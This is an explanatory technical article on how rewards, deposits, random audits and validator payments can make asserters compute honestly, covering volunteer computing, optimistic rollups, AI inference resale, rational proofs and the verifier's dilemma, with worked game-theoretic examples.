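# Incentives for honest outsourced computation: when asserters and validators compute correctly in a Nash equilibrium

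## The problem, the players and the game-theory terms

Outsourced computation is the practice of paying another party to run a program and report its output. A buyer who has no reason to trust the seller needs some assurance that the output is correct. *State of the Art Report* (Woodcock, Andersen and colleagues, 2022) surveys the cryptographic approach, in which the seller attaches a proof to each result that the buyer can check with far less effort than the computation took. Another approach doesn't prove individual results, but uses rewards, deposits, fines and random checks so that a seller who wants to maximize earnings will compute correctly. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose payoffs depend on other people's choices, is used to work out when these incentives succeed.

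A client wants the value f(x), where f is a program and x its input, and hires a stranger to compute it. Running f on x once costs C in electricity and machine time. For many programs, the only sure way to check a reported value is to run f on x again, which costs another C, so a client prepared to recompute everything would have no reason to hire anyone. Some problems are easier to check than to solve. For example, finding the factors of a large number is hard, but anyone can check them by multiplying them together.

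In the simplest contract, the client pays a reward R on delivery. The stranger can run f and keep R − C, or use a method that costs less, c', but sometimes gives a wrong answer. A guess costs next to nothing. The client cannot tell which method was used and pays R either way, so the stranger always keeps more by using the cheaper one. The temptation is greater when the answer is predictable. *Incentivizing Outsourced Computation* (Belenkiy, Chase and colleagues, 2008) gives the example of a job to check whether some radio telescope data shows signs of alien life, where a worker who answers "no" without looking will nearly always be right.

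SETI@home is a real counterpart to that example. Starting in 1999, it sent recordings from the Arecibo radio telescope to volunteers, whose home computers searched them for signals. Volunteers earned no money, only credit and a place in public rankings, but some cheated to get these. Belenkiy and colleagues describe two altered versions of the program. One user's "optimized" version returned outputs that the official program could not reproduce but that were otherwise indistinguishable from genuine ones. Another version returned bogus results without doing any computation. Matt Lebofsky, a member of the SETI@home staff, admitted in December 1999 that they could not tell which results came from altered programs. His posting is reproduced in Patch-free-Processing's *SETI@home Quotations* (2001). His colleague Eric Korpela thought the most likely fraud was a null result, a report that the data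 contained nothing.

Biersdorfer (2001), in *The Search for E.T. Yields Earthly Cheats*, reported that volunteers had apparently tampered with fewer than 1 percent of the work units, yet the project's coordinator, David Anderson, estimated that in some months the project used half of its resources to find cheaters. Korpela wrote that the program's second version lacked a planned search for pulsed signals because most of the programming effort had gone into making the software hard to alter.

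### Who takes part

The asserter runs the computation f(x) and states its result. Validators are paid to check that result, either by approving or rejecting it or by computing f(x) again. The client wants the result and pays for it. A protocol, a fixed set of rules that software carries out, can take the client's place, collecting and paying out the money.

Before the work starts, the asserter locks up a deposit S, and in many designs the validators do too. A party found to have given a wrong result loses its deposit, which the blockchain literature calls slashing. Without a deposit, a client can do little to punish strangers who cheat. Biersdorfer noted that SETI@home's staff could cancel a cheater's account, but that the cheater could open another. In place of a deposit, Belenkiy and colleagues use a running balance, and their client gives no job to a worker whose credit would not cover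 the fine. When two results differ, a procedure called arbitration has to determine who was right before anyone loses money. In the simplest case, the client arbitrates by running f itself.

### Three settings

Volunteer computing is the oldest of the settings and the only one where the reward is often just reputation. In 2005 SETI@home moved to BOINC, a general platform for such projects. *BOINC* (2019) describes its main defence, replication: the server sends each job to two unrelated computers, accepts the result if they agree, and otherwise tries a third. Volunteers get credit only for results that pass. Replication fails for programs that nearly always give the same answer, such as tests of whether a number is prime, because a cheater who always returns that answer will usually match. The remedy is to require extra output that depends on intermediate steps. Replication also wastes at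 least half of the computing power. *SETI@home* (2025), the project team's own account, reports that the loss fell to a few percent once the server stopped duplicating most of the work sent to computers with a run of verified results, while still testing them at random. Commercial clouds raise the same problem, but Woodcock and colleagues point out that replication assumes failures are unrelated, and cloud machines often share the same hardware and software.

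In optimistic rollups, real money depends on honest computation. A blockchain is a ledger that many computers maintain jointly, and running every transaction on all of them is slow. A rollup runs the transactions elsewhere and posts only a claim about the resulting balances. An optimistic rollup accepts the claim unless somebody challenges it in time, usually within a week. *One Node, Two Roles* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) explains that a single honest validator is enough to stop a false claim. Anyone can be a validator on the two largest such systems, Base and Arbitrum, but Arbitrum requires validators to lock up at least 3,600 ETH (the currency of the Ethereum blockchain), and nobody pays validators for checking claims that turn out to be correct. A dishonest asserter can gain far more by stealing the assets a rollup holds than by saving computing time. In a worked example,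 *Incentive Schemes for Rollup Validators* (Mamageishvili and Felten, 2023) puts the cost of one check at $1 and the sum open to theft at $1 billion.

The newest of the three is AI inference, which means running a trained model on a user's input. Zhang and Wang (2024), in *Proof of Sampling*, use it as their main application. In their example, a client pays an unknown server for an answer from Llama2-70B, a model with 70 billion parameters, but gets one from the 13-billion-parameter version; c' is then the cost of running the smaller model. The answer looks plausible, so the client can't easily detect the switch. Something similar already happens with unofficial resellers of model access. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, found 17 such resellers in the code behind 187 research papers. They examined three of them closely, and 11 of the 24 endpoints they tested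 failed a check of the model's identity. On a medical exam benchmark, one Google model scored about 84% through the official service and about 37% through the resellers. Such identity checks are statistical and do not prove which model was running, but they are cheap. The test in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) needs 250 short requests and costs less than five cents. It measures the seller's behaviour over many requests, so it can't show whether any particular answer came from the right model. A seller who recognises the test can also send those requests to the genuine model and cheat on the rest.

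### Proofs and trusted hardware

A cryptographic proof would make most of this unnecessary, since it certifies the individual result whatever the seller's motives. Checking a proof takes milliseconds to seconds, but producing one is slow. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, report that proving one pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over a prompt of 2,048 tokens (word fragments) takes nearly 15 minutes on a data-centre graphics processor. Proving one step of fine-tuning, which adjusts a trained model with new data, takes about a thousand times as long as the step itself. AI chips are fast because they do low-precision arithmetic, whereas these proofs need exact arithmetic on much longer numbers and have to account for every intermediate value.

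These overheads are falling. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measures 388 seconds for an established system to prove one inference of the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2, and proposes a protocol that commits to the same computation in about 6 milliseconds but produces a larger proof. In August 2026 the company Attestable announced proofs at 53 tokens per second for Gemma 4 31B, a 31-billion-parameter model, on a single NVIDIA H100 processor. noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference* notes that inputs are limited to 16,000 tokens, that matrix multiplications are rounded to integers, and that there is no published figure for total proving time or memory. The resources needed to produce such a proof are therefore still unclear.

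Another approach is trusted hardware, in which a chip runs the program in a sealed area and signs a statement about which software ran there. This is fast, but the client has to trust the chip's maker. According to noze, NVIDIA excludes sophisticated physical attacks from what its H100 protects against. *Optimistic TEE-Rollups* (2025) therefore combines the H100's protected mode with random cryptographic spot checks.

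Incentives are cheaper than proofs but give a weaker guarantee. A client who has one result in ten recomputed adds roughly a tenth to the computing bill. For the other nine results, the client knows only that a rational asserter, one who maximises its expected earnings, would have had no reason to falsify them. Even that depends on how well the client has estimated what the asserter stood to gain and whom it might be working with.

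### Equilibrium in a two-by-two game

Notation varies between papers. For example, Mamageishvili and Felten use R for the deposit, while Belenkiy and colleagues use r for the reward. The notation below mostly follows Zhang and Wang.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| C | cost of computing the result correctly once | 1 |
| c' | cost of a cheaper method that can give wrong results | 0 |
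| R | reward for an accepted result (R_A for the asserter and R_V for all validators together, where they differ) | 5 |
| S | deposit, lost for a wrong result | 5 |
| p | probability that a given result undergoes a check | the validator decides |
| r | share of participants that one party controls or can coordinate | 0 |

Suppose one asserter and one validator each choose an action without seeing the other's choice. The asserter either computes f(x) or cheats by guessing, and every guess is wrong. The validator either checks the result, at a cost of 1, or stays idle. It receives the asserter's deposit only if it catches a wrong result. Each cell lists the asserter's payoff first and the validator's second.

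| | Validator checks | Validator stays idle |
|---|---|---|
| **Asserter computes** | 4, −1 | 4, 0 |
| **Asserter cheats** | −5, 4 | 5, 0 |

A pure strategy is one definite action, such as "compute". A Nash equilibrium is a choice of strategies, one for each player, from which no player gains by deviating alone. This game has no equilibrium in pure strategies, because in every cell of the payoff table some player gains by switching. If the asserter computes and the validator checks, the validator gains 1 by staying idle instead. If the validator is idle, the asserter gets 5 by cheating and only 4 by computing. If the asserter cheats, the validator gets 4 by checking and 0 by staying idle. Once the validator checks, the asserter does better to compute. This cycle, in which the validator has no reason to check an honest asserter but the asserter gains by cheating when unchecked, is called the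 verifier's dilemma.

The game does have an equilibrium in mixed strategies, in which the players choose among actions at random with fixed probabilities. Each player's probabilities must leave the other indifferent, because a player who strictly preferred one action would always take it. If the validator checks with probability p, cheating earns the asserter 5(1 − p) − 5p on average. This equals the 4 it gets for honest work when p = 0.1. If the asserter cheats with probability q, checking earns the validator 5q − 1 on average, which equals the 0 it gets for not checking when q = 0.2. So the asserter cheats 20% of the time, the validator checks 10% of the time, and 18% of all results (0.2 × 0.9) are wrong and go unnoticed. This is an equilibrium because neither player can do better by changing only its own strategy, even though the client gets poor service.

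Suppose the client now pays the validator 2 for every check. Checking then earns the validator 1 if the asserter computes and 6 if it cheats, while staying idle earns 0. Checking is therefore a dominant strategy, meaning it is best whatever the other player does. An asserter who understands this computes, because computing earns 4 and cheating against a validator who checks earns −5. The game now has exactly one equilibrium, in pure strategies, and the result is always correct. Computing is still not dominant for the asserter, who would cheat if it expected the validator to stay idle. This fix also assumes that the client can tell a real check from a pretended one.

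A game can have several equilibria, so proving that honest work is one of them does not rule out the players settling into another in which everyone cheats. Zhang and Wang therefore emphasize the claim that their protocol has a unique Nash equilibrium in pure strategies, in which every participant is honest.

The example also assumes that the asserter and the validator are separate parties (r = 0). If one party controls both, slashing only returns the deposit to that party. Mamageishvili and Felten note that real systems therefore destroy part of a slashed deposit and pay the validator only the rest.

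### Two conditions for honest work

A client gets honest work only if two inequalities hold. The incentive condition is that honest work pays more than cheating, and the participation condition is that it pays at least as much as staying out. To meet the participation condition for an asserter, R must be at least C plus what the locked deposit could have earned elsewhere.

Either can hold without the other. If the client pays on delivery without checking, with R = 5 and C = 1, asserters will take the job but earn more by cheating. If C rises to 6 and the validator checks every result, an honest asserter loses 1 and a cheat loses 5, so honesty is better than cheating but nobody takes the job. Belenkiy and colleagues note in passing that a worker would refuse too low a reward, so they assume the client sets it high enough.

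Larger deposits help with the first condition by making cheating more expensive, but they can hurt the second by tying up more money. Anchuri and colleagues list the locked stake as one reason validating a rollup does not suit most parties. Published conditions do not always cover both. For example, Zhang and Wang assume that R_A − C > −S, which means that earning the reward, minus the computation cost, is better than losing the deposit. With a reward of 1, a computation cost of 3 and a deposit of 5, this assumption holds, but an honest asserter loses 2 on every job.

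## One worker and random audits: reward, fine and checking rate

In the two-by-two game, the validator checked only when checking paid. This problem goes away if the client does the checking and commits to a fixed rate. Suppose the client recomputes each result with probability p, chooses which results to recompute only after the asserter has delivered them, and reports the outcomes truthfully. We have to assume truthful reporting because a client who keeps slashed deposits would gain by calling a correct result wrong.

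An honest asserter earns R − C. An asserter who makes up an answer at no cost, and always gets it wrong, keeps R if the client does not check and loses S if the client does. That comes to (1 − p)R − pS on average, or R − p(R + S). So honest work pays more when

p(R + S) > C.

The left side is the average loss from cheating, which is the chance of a check times the sum of the reward and the deposit. The right side is the amount cheating saves. Liu, Ma and Zhang (2021), in *Optimizing Fund Allocation for Game-based Verifiable Computation Outsourcing*, rearrange the same inequality to get a minimum checking rate of C/(R + S). Their client hires a trusted third party to recompute the result, so the deposit must also cover that party's fee.

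Cheating on only some of the jobs doesn't help the asserter, since its average earnings then fall between those of honest work and those of cheating on every job. This holds only if the asserter can't tell which jobs the client will check. Pham, Khouzani and Cid (2014), in *Optimal Contracts for Outsourced Computation*, point out that a client with limited machine time might easily break this condition by checking one result, then the next to arrive after that check finishes, and so on. An asserter could learn the pattern and work honestly only on the jobs it expects to be checked.

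Most shortcuts are better than a guess that is always wrong. Let the cheaper method cost c' and give the right result with probability q. Recomputing exposes it only when its answer is wrong, so the client catches it with probability p(1 − q), and the incentive condition becomes

p(R + S) > (C − c') / (1 − q).

Suppose the seller's 13-billion-parameter model costs a fifth as much to run as the 70-billion-parameter model it replaces and gives the same answer 60% of the time. The right side is then 0.8C/0.4 = 2C. The client needs twice as much at stake, or twice as many checks, as it would to deter an asserter who guesses and is always wrong. A shortcut that saves less money can therefore be harder to deter if it is right often enough.

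### Setting the fine without knowing the asserter's costs

To use this condition the client has to know c' and q for every shortcut the asserter might have. Belenkiy and colleagues avoid the costs altogether, because asserters value their machines differently and the value changes with how busy the machines are. Their client chooses a minimum accuracy ε. A method that is right with probability ε gets caught with probability P = p(1 − ε). Their Theorem 1 states that if

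S/R ≥ (1 − P)/P,

a rational asserter who takes the job returns correct results at least a fraction ε of the time. The proof is short. The inequality is the same as P(R + S) ≥ R, so for any method less accurate than ε, the expected penalty wipes out the whole reward before the asserter has paid for any computing. Such an asserter would do better to refuse the job.

Theorem 1 compares cheating with staying out, but the asserter's real alternative is to do the job honestly and earn R − C. Honest work is the better choice whenever the expected penalty for cheating exceeds the cost saved, C − c'. Nobody takes a job unless R is at least C, so a penalty as large as R is normally more than enough. The theorem's condition is therefore sufficient but not necessary. When R = 5 and C = 1, it requires a penalty five times as large as needed to deter a shortcut that costs nothing, but the client can apply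 it without estimating anyone's costs. The guarantee covers only methods that are correct with probability at most ε, so an asserter may still use a cheaper method that is right more often. As ε approaches 1, the required fine grows without limit.

The table gives the deposit needed when R = 5, C = 1 and the shortcut is free. The cost of checking is based on the assumption that the client also pays 1 to run the computation.

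| Checking rate p | Average cost of checking, per result | Deposit, if the guess is always wrong | Deposit by the rule of Belenkiy and colleagues, same guess | Deposit, if the guess is right 99% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1 | 5 | 45 | 995 |
| 1% | 0.01 | 95 | 495 | 9,995 |
| 0.1% | 0.001 | 995 | 4,995 | 99,995 |

The deposits in the third and fifth columns leave the asserter exactly indifferent, so the client has to ask for slightly more. Lowering the checking rate from 10% to 1% saves the client 0.09 per result and adds 90 to the deposit in the third column. Lowering it further to 0.1% saves only 0.009 and adds 900. Belenkiy and colleagues also consider giving one job to several asserters and recomputing only when they disagree. This reduces checking but fails if all the asserters return the same wrong answer.

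### Answers that are easy to guess

The last column shows the radio telescope job, assuming that "no" is the right answer 99% of the time. Guessing "no" takes no computation, and when the client recomputes a guessed result, the guess is correct 99 times out of 100, so even with one result in ten checked, the deposit has to be about a thousand times the cost of the job. The few wrong guesses are also the worst possible errors, because they miss the rare "yes" that the client is paying to find. Belenkiy and colleagues had the same problem in their own project, where a bank wanted to outsource the checking of electronic coins and nearly every coin was valid.

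Their remedy is to make the asserter return something that it can't guess. A program is a sequence of small operations, each of which turns one state of the machine into the next. The asserter joins these states together and puts them through a hash function, which turns an input of any length into a short string that changes unpredictably if any part of the input changes. It sends this hash with the answer. A client who checks the job runs the same program and compares both the answer and the hash. An asserter who answers "no" without running the program now also has to guess the hash, and if the hash has 160 bits, for example, its chance of success is 1 in 2^160. For practical purposes q falls from 0.99 to zero, and at a checking rate of 10% the deposit falls from 995 back to 5.

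The asserter could still run the program on some jobs and guess on the rest. Belenkiy and colleagues assume that nothing works better than this. Under what they call the Unique Inner State Assumption, a method that costs a fraction γ of the full computation gets all the intermediate states right with probability at most γ, plus a negligible amount. Their Theorem 2 extends this from the states to the hash, on the usual idealisation that the hash function behaves like a random one. The general incentive condition then simplifies. An asserter who does a fraction γ of the work saves (1 − γ)C and is wrong with probability of about 1 − γ, so dividing one by the other gives C again, whatever γ is. The client is back to p(R + S) > C and no longer has to know anything about shortcuts. Theorem 3 gives a safe version: if R > C and S/R ≥ 1/p, a rational asserter runs the prescribed program. (There is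 also a lower limit on p, but it is so small that it never matters.)

Whether this assumption is reliable depends on the program and its inputs. It fails if the asserter has seen the same input before and kept the hash, or if it can reuse states from a similar job. It also fails if the program has one long operation with a predictable outcome and only that outcome goes into the hash, since the asserter can then skip the operation and fill in the likely result. The operations therefore have to be small enough that guessing their output is no easier than computing it. Hashing also rules out honest improvements, because an asserter with a faster program that reaches the same answer by different steps would lose its deposit. The program also has to be deterministic, so if it uses random numbers, the client must supply the seed.

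### The cheapest contract

Many combinations of reward, deposit and checking rate satisfy the incentive condition, and a client wants the cheapest. Finding it is a problem in contract theory, the branch of economics that studies how to pay for effort the payer cannot observe. *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* (Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) describes the field's basic method as tying payments to outcomes. Pham and colleagues apply the field's standard model, in which a principal (here the client) offers terms and an agent (the asserter) decides whether to accept them and how hard to work.

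In Pham and colleagues' model, the client pays *R* for each result and *a* for each check, so at a checking rate of *p* it pays *R* + *pa* per result on average. To keep the problem realistic, the model caps the reward at *R*_max, the checking rate at *p*_max, and the fine at *S*_max, which may simply be the deposit. Without the cap on the fine, the problem would be trivial, since a large enough fine deters cheating at any checking rate above zero. Pham and colleagues object that nobody would believe in such a fine, because the client could never collect it.

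Let K be (C − c')/(1 − q), the right side of the general incentive condition, and let H be the lowest reward the asserter will accept, which is C plus whatever it could earn elsewhere. The client then minimises R + pa subject to p(R + S) ≥ K and R ≥ H.

The client should always set the fine to its maximum, S_max, because in this model the fine costs the client nothing and an honest asserter never pays it. (In practice, locking up money has a cost, which the model ignores.) A higher reward R gives the asserter more to lose, so the client can check less often. A checking rate of p = K/(R + S_max) is enough. The client's expected cost is then R + aK/(R + S_max), which is lowest when R + S_max = √(aK). If H + S_max is at least √(aK), the client should pay H, the minimum the asserter will accept. Otherwise, it should raise the reward above H until R + S_max = √(aK), because the extra reward costs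 less than the checks it replaces.

If the required p exceeds p_max, the client checks at p_max and raises the reward until the incentive condition holds. If p_max(R_max + S_max) is less than K, no contract will produce honest work.

Pham and colleagues plot a case with C = 400, K = 450, a = 1,200 and p_max = 0.7. If the asserter has nothing to earn elsewhere and the client's budget is large enough, their formulas give these contracts:

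| Highest fine | Reward | Checking rate | Client's average bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 735 | 61% | 1,470 |
| 335 | 400 | 61% | 1,135 |
| 1,000 | 400 | 32% | 786 |
| 10,000 | 400 | 4.3% | 452 |

Honest work is possible even without a fine, when the only punishment is that the asserter doesn't get paid. But the client then pays nearly twice the computation cost and still checks most of the results. Its bill of 1,470 is also more than the 1,200 cost of checking a result. If checking means recomputing, a client with enough capacity would do better to run the jobs itself, and Pham and colleagues prove that such a client should outsource either everything or nothing. This client can recompute at most 70% of the jobs, so it has to outsource.

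The client pays a reward of at least C, plus the cost of the checks. A client who can run the computation as cheaply as the asserter therefore saves nothing by outsourcing it. Random audits make sense for a client whose own computing costs more than the asserter's, or who doesn't have enough computing capacity.

The client can check less often by paying more for results that a check has confirmed. Suppose C = 1, a guess is always wrong, and the deposit and maximum reward are both 5. Under the best contract with a single reward, the client pays 1 and checks 17% of the results. With two rewards, the client pays 5 for a confirmed result and 0.56 for an unchecked one. The asserter still earns 1 per job on average, but the client needs to check only 10% of the results. Most jobs go unchecked and pay less than they cost to do, so the asserter relies on occasional checks to make up the difference.

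These calculations assume that the asserter cares only about average earnings. Many people are risk-averse, meaning they prefer a certain sum to a gamble with the same average. Pham and colleagues show that their single-reward contract still deters a risk-averse asserter from cheating, because honest work pays a fixed amount and cheating is a gamble. This reasoning doesn't apply to the two-reward contract, where honest work is also a gamble.

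### Rare checks and heavy fines

As the highest fine rises in the table above, the checking rate falls towards zero and the client's bill approaches the bare reward of 400. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay first published in 1968, reaches the same result for crime. He counts the cost to society as the harm done plus the cost of catching, convicting and punishing offenders. If offenders care only about their average payoff, the number of offences depends on the probability of conviction multiplied by the fine. Halving the probability and doubling the fine leaves the number of offences and the harm unchanged, but society spends less on police and courts. Each further halving saves something, though less than the one before, so the cheapest policy is to convict almost nobody and give those few enormous fines. If offenders are risk-averse, the argument is stronger, because a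 small chance of a huge fine deters them more than a larger chance of a smaller fine with the same average.

Becker didn't think this described real offenders. He cites two studies of seven serious crimes in the United States, by Smigel and Ehrlich, which found that the probability of conviction usually had more effect than the severity of the punishment. In his model, this means that offenders like risk, at least in the range of punishments studied. For such offenders, a rare but heavy fine deters less than a frequent, moderate one with the same average, and the best probability of conviction is no longer close to zero. An asserter who likes risk could cheat even when p(R + S) > C.

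Becker also notes that judges and juries may be unwilling to convict. Outsourced computation has a similar difficulty if a check mistakenly rejects a correct result, which Pham and colleagues assume never happens. At a checking rate of 0.1% and a deposit of 995, such a mistake makes an honest asserter lose 1,000 at once, which is its profit from 250 jobs in the running example.

### Paying for the right answer without recomputing it

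Every scheme so far relies on a client who can recompute at least a few results. *Rational Proofs* (Azar and Micali, 2012) requires no recomputation. The client runs one small random test and pays an amount that depends on both the answer and the test's outcome. The payments are chosen so that the right answer earns the most on average. The client never verifies the answer and relies on the asserter wanting to earn as much as possible.

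The idea comes from scoring rules, which pay a forecaster according to the probability they announced and what then happened. A strictly proper scoring rule pays most on average if the forecaster announces the probability they believe. Azar and Micali apply one such rule, Brier's, to a counting problem. The client has a logical formula with n variables, each true or false, and wants to know how many of the 2^n assignments make the formula true. Counting them can take an enormous amount of work, but testing a single assignment is easy.

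The asserter announces a number y. Let g = y/2^n be the share of assignments that this implies, and t the true share. The client picks one assignment at random and tests it. If it makes the formula true, the client pays 2g(2 − g), and otherwise 2(1 − g²). The random assignment makes the formula true with probability t, so the average payment works out as

2 − 2t + 2t² − 2(g − t)².

Only the last term depends on the asserter's answer, and it is zero when g = t. Any wrong answer lowers the average payment by 2(g − t)². Azar and Micali show that the method extends to every counting problem in the class #P, and the asserter sends only the answer.

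Suppose n = 10, so there are 1,024 assignments, and 256 of them make the formula true. The right answer, 256, earns 1.625 on average. Answering 512, which is wrong by a factor of two, earns 1.5 on average. Answering 257 lowers the asserter's average earnings by 2/1,024², or about 0.000002.

That last figure is a problem once computing costs something. An asserter could test 100 random assignments and report the share that worked, scaled up to 1,024. Its squared error would average t(1 − t)/100, or about 0.0019, so it would lose about 0.004 per job, roughly 0.2% of its pay, and skip nine-tenths of the work of testing every assignment. With 30 variables there are over a billion assignments, and an asserter that tested 100 at random would still lose only about 0.004. The theorem is correct that the right answer earns the highest payment, but it doesn't subtract the cost of finding that answer.

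Chen, McCauley and Singh (2018) make the same criticism in *Efficient Rational Proofs with Strong Utility-Gap Guarantees*, noting that an honest asserter may earn only a fraction of a cent more than a dishonest one. They measure this difference by the protocol's utility gap, u. If the client's budget is 1, a wrong answer costs the asserter at least 1/u, so a smaller u gives a stronger incentive to answer correctly. Raising the budget to B raises this minimum loss to B/u. They design protocols in which u is small, and in some cases constant regardless of the problem's size.

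Raising the budget is impractical in the counting example. To make an answer that is off by one cost the asserter at least C, the client would have to multiply every payment by about 524,000C, and would pay an honest asserter about 850,000 times the cost of the work. Subtracting a fixed sum from every payment would lower the average without changing the incentives, but some payments would then be negative, and the client would have to collect them from a deposit.

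An asserter with many clients can cheat even more easily by answering 512 without looking, which earns 1.5 whatever the test shows. In the time it takes to count one formula honestly, the asserter could give that answer to two clients and earn 3 instead of 1.625. Larger payments don't help, because they multiply both figures equally.

Later work has made the approach faster and less specialised. *How to Make Rational Arguments Practical and Extractable* (Campanelli, Ganesh and Gennaro, 2024) presents a version that is efficient enough for real programs on ordinary hardware and has the client read only a small part of the input. One of its components checks a calculation by following a single path through it. The asserter states the final output and the two values that went into the last operation. The client checks that operation, picks one of the two values at random, asks what went into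 it, and repeats this until it reaches the original input.

If the output is false and every operation on the path looks right, at least one of the two values at each step must be false, and the client picks a false one at least half of the time. Over d steps, the chance of catching the lie is therefore at least 1 in 2^d, and possibly no higher. For a calculation 20 steps deep, that is about one in a million. If the asserter loses R + S only when caught, the condition p(R + S) > C still applies, so R + S has to be about a million times what the lie saves.

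## Why validators who only approve or reject stop checking

In the audit schemes above, the client recomputes results itself and keeps to the checking rate it has announced. A protocol that acts in the client's place usually can't recompute results, because it is meant to avoid running f. It has to rely on validators, who pay for their own checks and will skip them if that earns more. In the simplest designs, a validator either approves or rejects a result. Optimistic rollups work this way too, since a validator who doesn't challenge a claim has in effect approved it.

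Luu, Teutsch and colleagues named the verifier's dilemma in *Demystifying Incentives in the Consensus Computer* (2015). They wrote about miners, the computers that maintain a cryptocurrency's ledger. Miners race to solve a puzzle, and the winner adds the next block of transactions and receives new coins. The rules tell every other miner to check that block before building on it, but nobody pays them to. On Ethereum, where a transaction can run a program, checking a block means running its programs again.

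*A scalable verification solution for blockchains* (Teutsch and Reitwießner, 2017) describes the choice a miner faces. Checking a large block puts the miner behind in the race for the next one, but a miner who skips the check may build on a block that the others reject and get nothing for its own block. As long as invalid blocks are rare, skipping the check has the higher expected reward.

Two obvious remedies also fail. Paying validators for every verdict attracts them, but however high the fee, a validator who approves without checking earns as much as one who checks. Paying only for errors found rewards checking, but a validator who believes there are no errors has no reason to look for them.

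### The impossibility theorem

Zhao, Chen and Zhou (2024), in *It Takes Two*, turn the dilemma into a theorem. It has three conditions:

- A validator's report can take only two values, such as "approve" and "reject".
- A check of an honest result always ends in approval.
- Checking costs something.

Under these conditions, no system of payments has a pure-strategy Nash equilibrium in which the asserter and the validators are all honest.

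Suppose, for contradiction, that there is a Nash equilibrium in which the asserter and every validator compute correctly. Since the asserter's result is correct, a validator that checks it will approve. If one validator instead approves without checking while everyone else stays honest, it sends the same report, receives the same payment and saves the cost of the check. It therefore gains by deviating, which contradicts the assumption.

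This holds regardless of the size of the payments. A protocol can set a huge bounty for catching a false result and a huge penalty for approving one, but if all results are correct, nobody collects the bounty or pays the penalty. The proof assumes that payments depend only on what people report. That assumption didn't hold in the two-by-two game, where paying for checks worked because the client could tell a real check from a pretended one.

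Designers still make claims that are hard to reconcile with the theorem. *A Protocol for Trustless Verification Under Uncertainty* (2025) argues that correctness is a Nash equilibrium because challenging any false claim is profitable. In its model, a challenger estimates how likely a result is to be wrong and can verify an error at a cost F. But if every asserter computes correctly, that likelihood is zero, and a challenger who spends F on checking gets nothing back. The argument shows that someone who already knows about an error will report it, but not that anyone will check for errors in the first place.

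A protocol can avoid the problem by removing any of the three conditions. It can remove the first by asking for more than a yes or no, for example by having validators report the result they computed themselves. It can remove the second by planting results it knows are wrong. Teutsch and Reitwießner's protocol, TrueBit, forces asserters to submit a wrong answer about once in every thousand tasks and pays a jackpot to validators who catch it. *BAR Nash Equilibrium and Application to Blockchain Design* (Reynouard, Gorelkina and Laraki, 2024) finds that fines combined with forced errors restore honest behaviour in a blockchain that decides by vote. Zhao and colleagues add that AI inference may not need planted errors, because the randomness in the computation can serve the same purpose.

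The third condition fails if checking is free. Landis (2023), in *Incentive Non-Compatibility of Optimistic Rollups*, proves that the intended outcome, in which the asserter is honest and the validator challenges only false claims, is then an equilibrium. In practice, checking is almost free for some parties. Landis mentions frequent users and traders who run a validator because they need their own up-to-date copy of the ledger, so they would do the computation anyway.

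Protocol designers can also settle for a mixed equilibrium instead of a pure one, so that some results are false and some checks don't happen. Zhao and colleagues cite opML, a protocol for AI inference on a blockchain. In its equilibrium, the asserter cheats and the validator checks, each with a constant probability. Whether that is acceptable depends on how large these probabilities are.

### How often validators check

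Mamageishvili and Felten work them out for a rollup. The asserter makes a true or false claim, and a validator decides whether to check it at a cost C. If the validator catches a false claim, it receives the asserter's deposit S. If it doesn't check and the claim is false, the asserter steals a sum U, which could be everything the rollup holds, and the validator loses L, which could be its own deposit. An honest asserter's earnings count as zero. The table again lists the asserter's payoff first.

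| | Validator checks | Validator doesn't check |
|---|---|---|
| **True claim** | 0, −C | 0, 0 |
| **False claim** | −S, S − C | U, −L |

If C were more than S + L, the validator would never check. Otherwise, the players' best responses cycle as in the two-by-two game, and the only equilibrium is mixed.

Let q be the share of claims that are false and p the share that the validator checks. Checking earns the validator qS − C on average, and not checking earns it −qL. These are equal when

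q = C/(S + L).

A false claim earns the asserter (1 − p)U − pS on average, and a true one earns nothing. These are equal when

p = U/(S + U).

A theft succeeds when a claim is false and the validator doesn't check it, which happens with probability

q(1 − p) = C/(S + L) × S/(S + U).

In Mamageishvili and Felten's example, a check costs $1, the rollup holds $1 billion, the asserter's deposit is $1 million and the validator stands to lose $100,000. About 0.9 claims in a million are then false, and the validator checks 99.9% of all claims. Thefts succeed in about 0.9 claims per billion, or roughly once every 125,000 years if the asserter makes one claim an hour.

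The average loss from theft is the failure rate times U, or 91 cents per claim. By the formula, it is always less than C, the cost of a single check, however much the rollup holds. A more valuable rollup tempts the asserter more, so the validator has to check more often to keep the asserter indifferent. Although the average loss is small, one successful theft would empty the rollup.

The checking rate of 99.9% also shows that random audits save little work when cheating means theft. Landis finds that a trusted program that checks each claim with a fixed probability must check more than U/(S + U) of them to deter the asserter, which is the rate in the mixed equilibrium. A client who only has to deter an asserter from cheating to save computing costs can check far less often, because the asserter gains much less by cheating.

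### Why a larger deposit means fewer checks

S appears in the denominator of the checking rate, so a larger deposit makes the validator check less. The checking rate only has to keep the asserter indifferent between honesty and cheating, and fewer checks are enough when the asserter has more to lose. The deposit is also the validator's bounty for catching a false claim, but a larger deposit makes false claims rarer, so checking is no more profitable than before.

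The two effects nearly cancel out. The table keeps the other values in the example fixed and changes only the asserter's deposit.

| Asserter's deposit | False claims, per million | Claims the validator doesn't check | Successful thefts, per billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | 5 | 0.01% | 0.50 |
| $1 million | 0.91 | 0.1% | 0.91 |
| $10 million | 0.099 | 1% | 0.98 |
| $100 million | 0.010 | 9% | 0.91 |
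| $1 billion | 0.001 | 50% | 0.50 |

Multiplying the deposit by 10,000 changes the rate of successful thefts by at most a factor of two. The rate is highest when the deposit S is the square root of UL, here $10 million, and falls on either side of it. The paper's summary on Arbitrum's research forum, *Incentive Schemes for (Optimistic) Rollup Validators*, lists a larger asserter's deposit among the ways to make failure less likely. Under the paper's formula, that is true only for deposits above $10 million in this example. Raising the deposit modestly from $1 million makes theft slightly more likely.

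A larger deposit reduces the number of false claims, which matters even if the validator catches nearly all of them, because every dispute delays the rollup. With no deposit, the asserter would lose nothing by lying and would do it every time. If L is greater than C, the validator would then check every time, so no theft would succeed, but every claim would end in a dispute.

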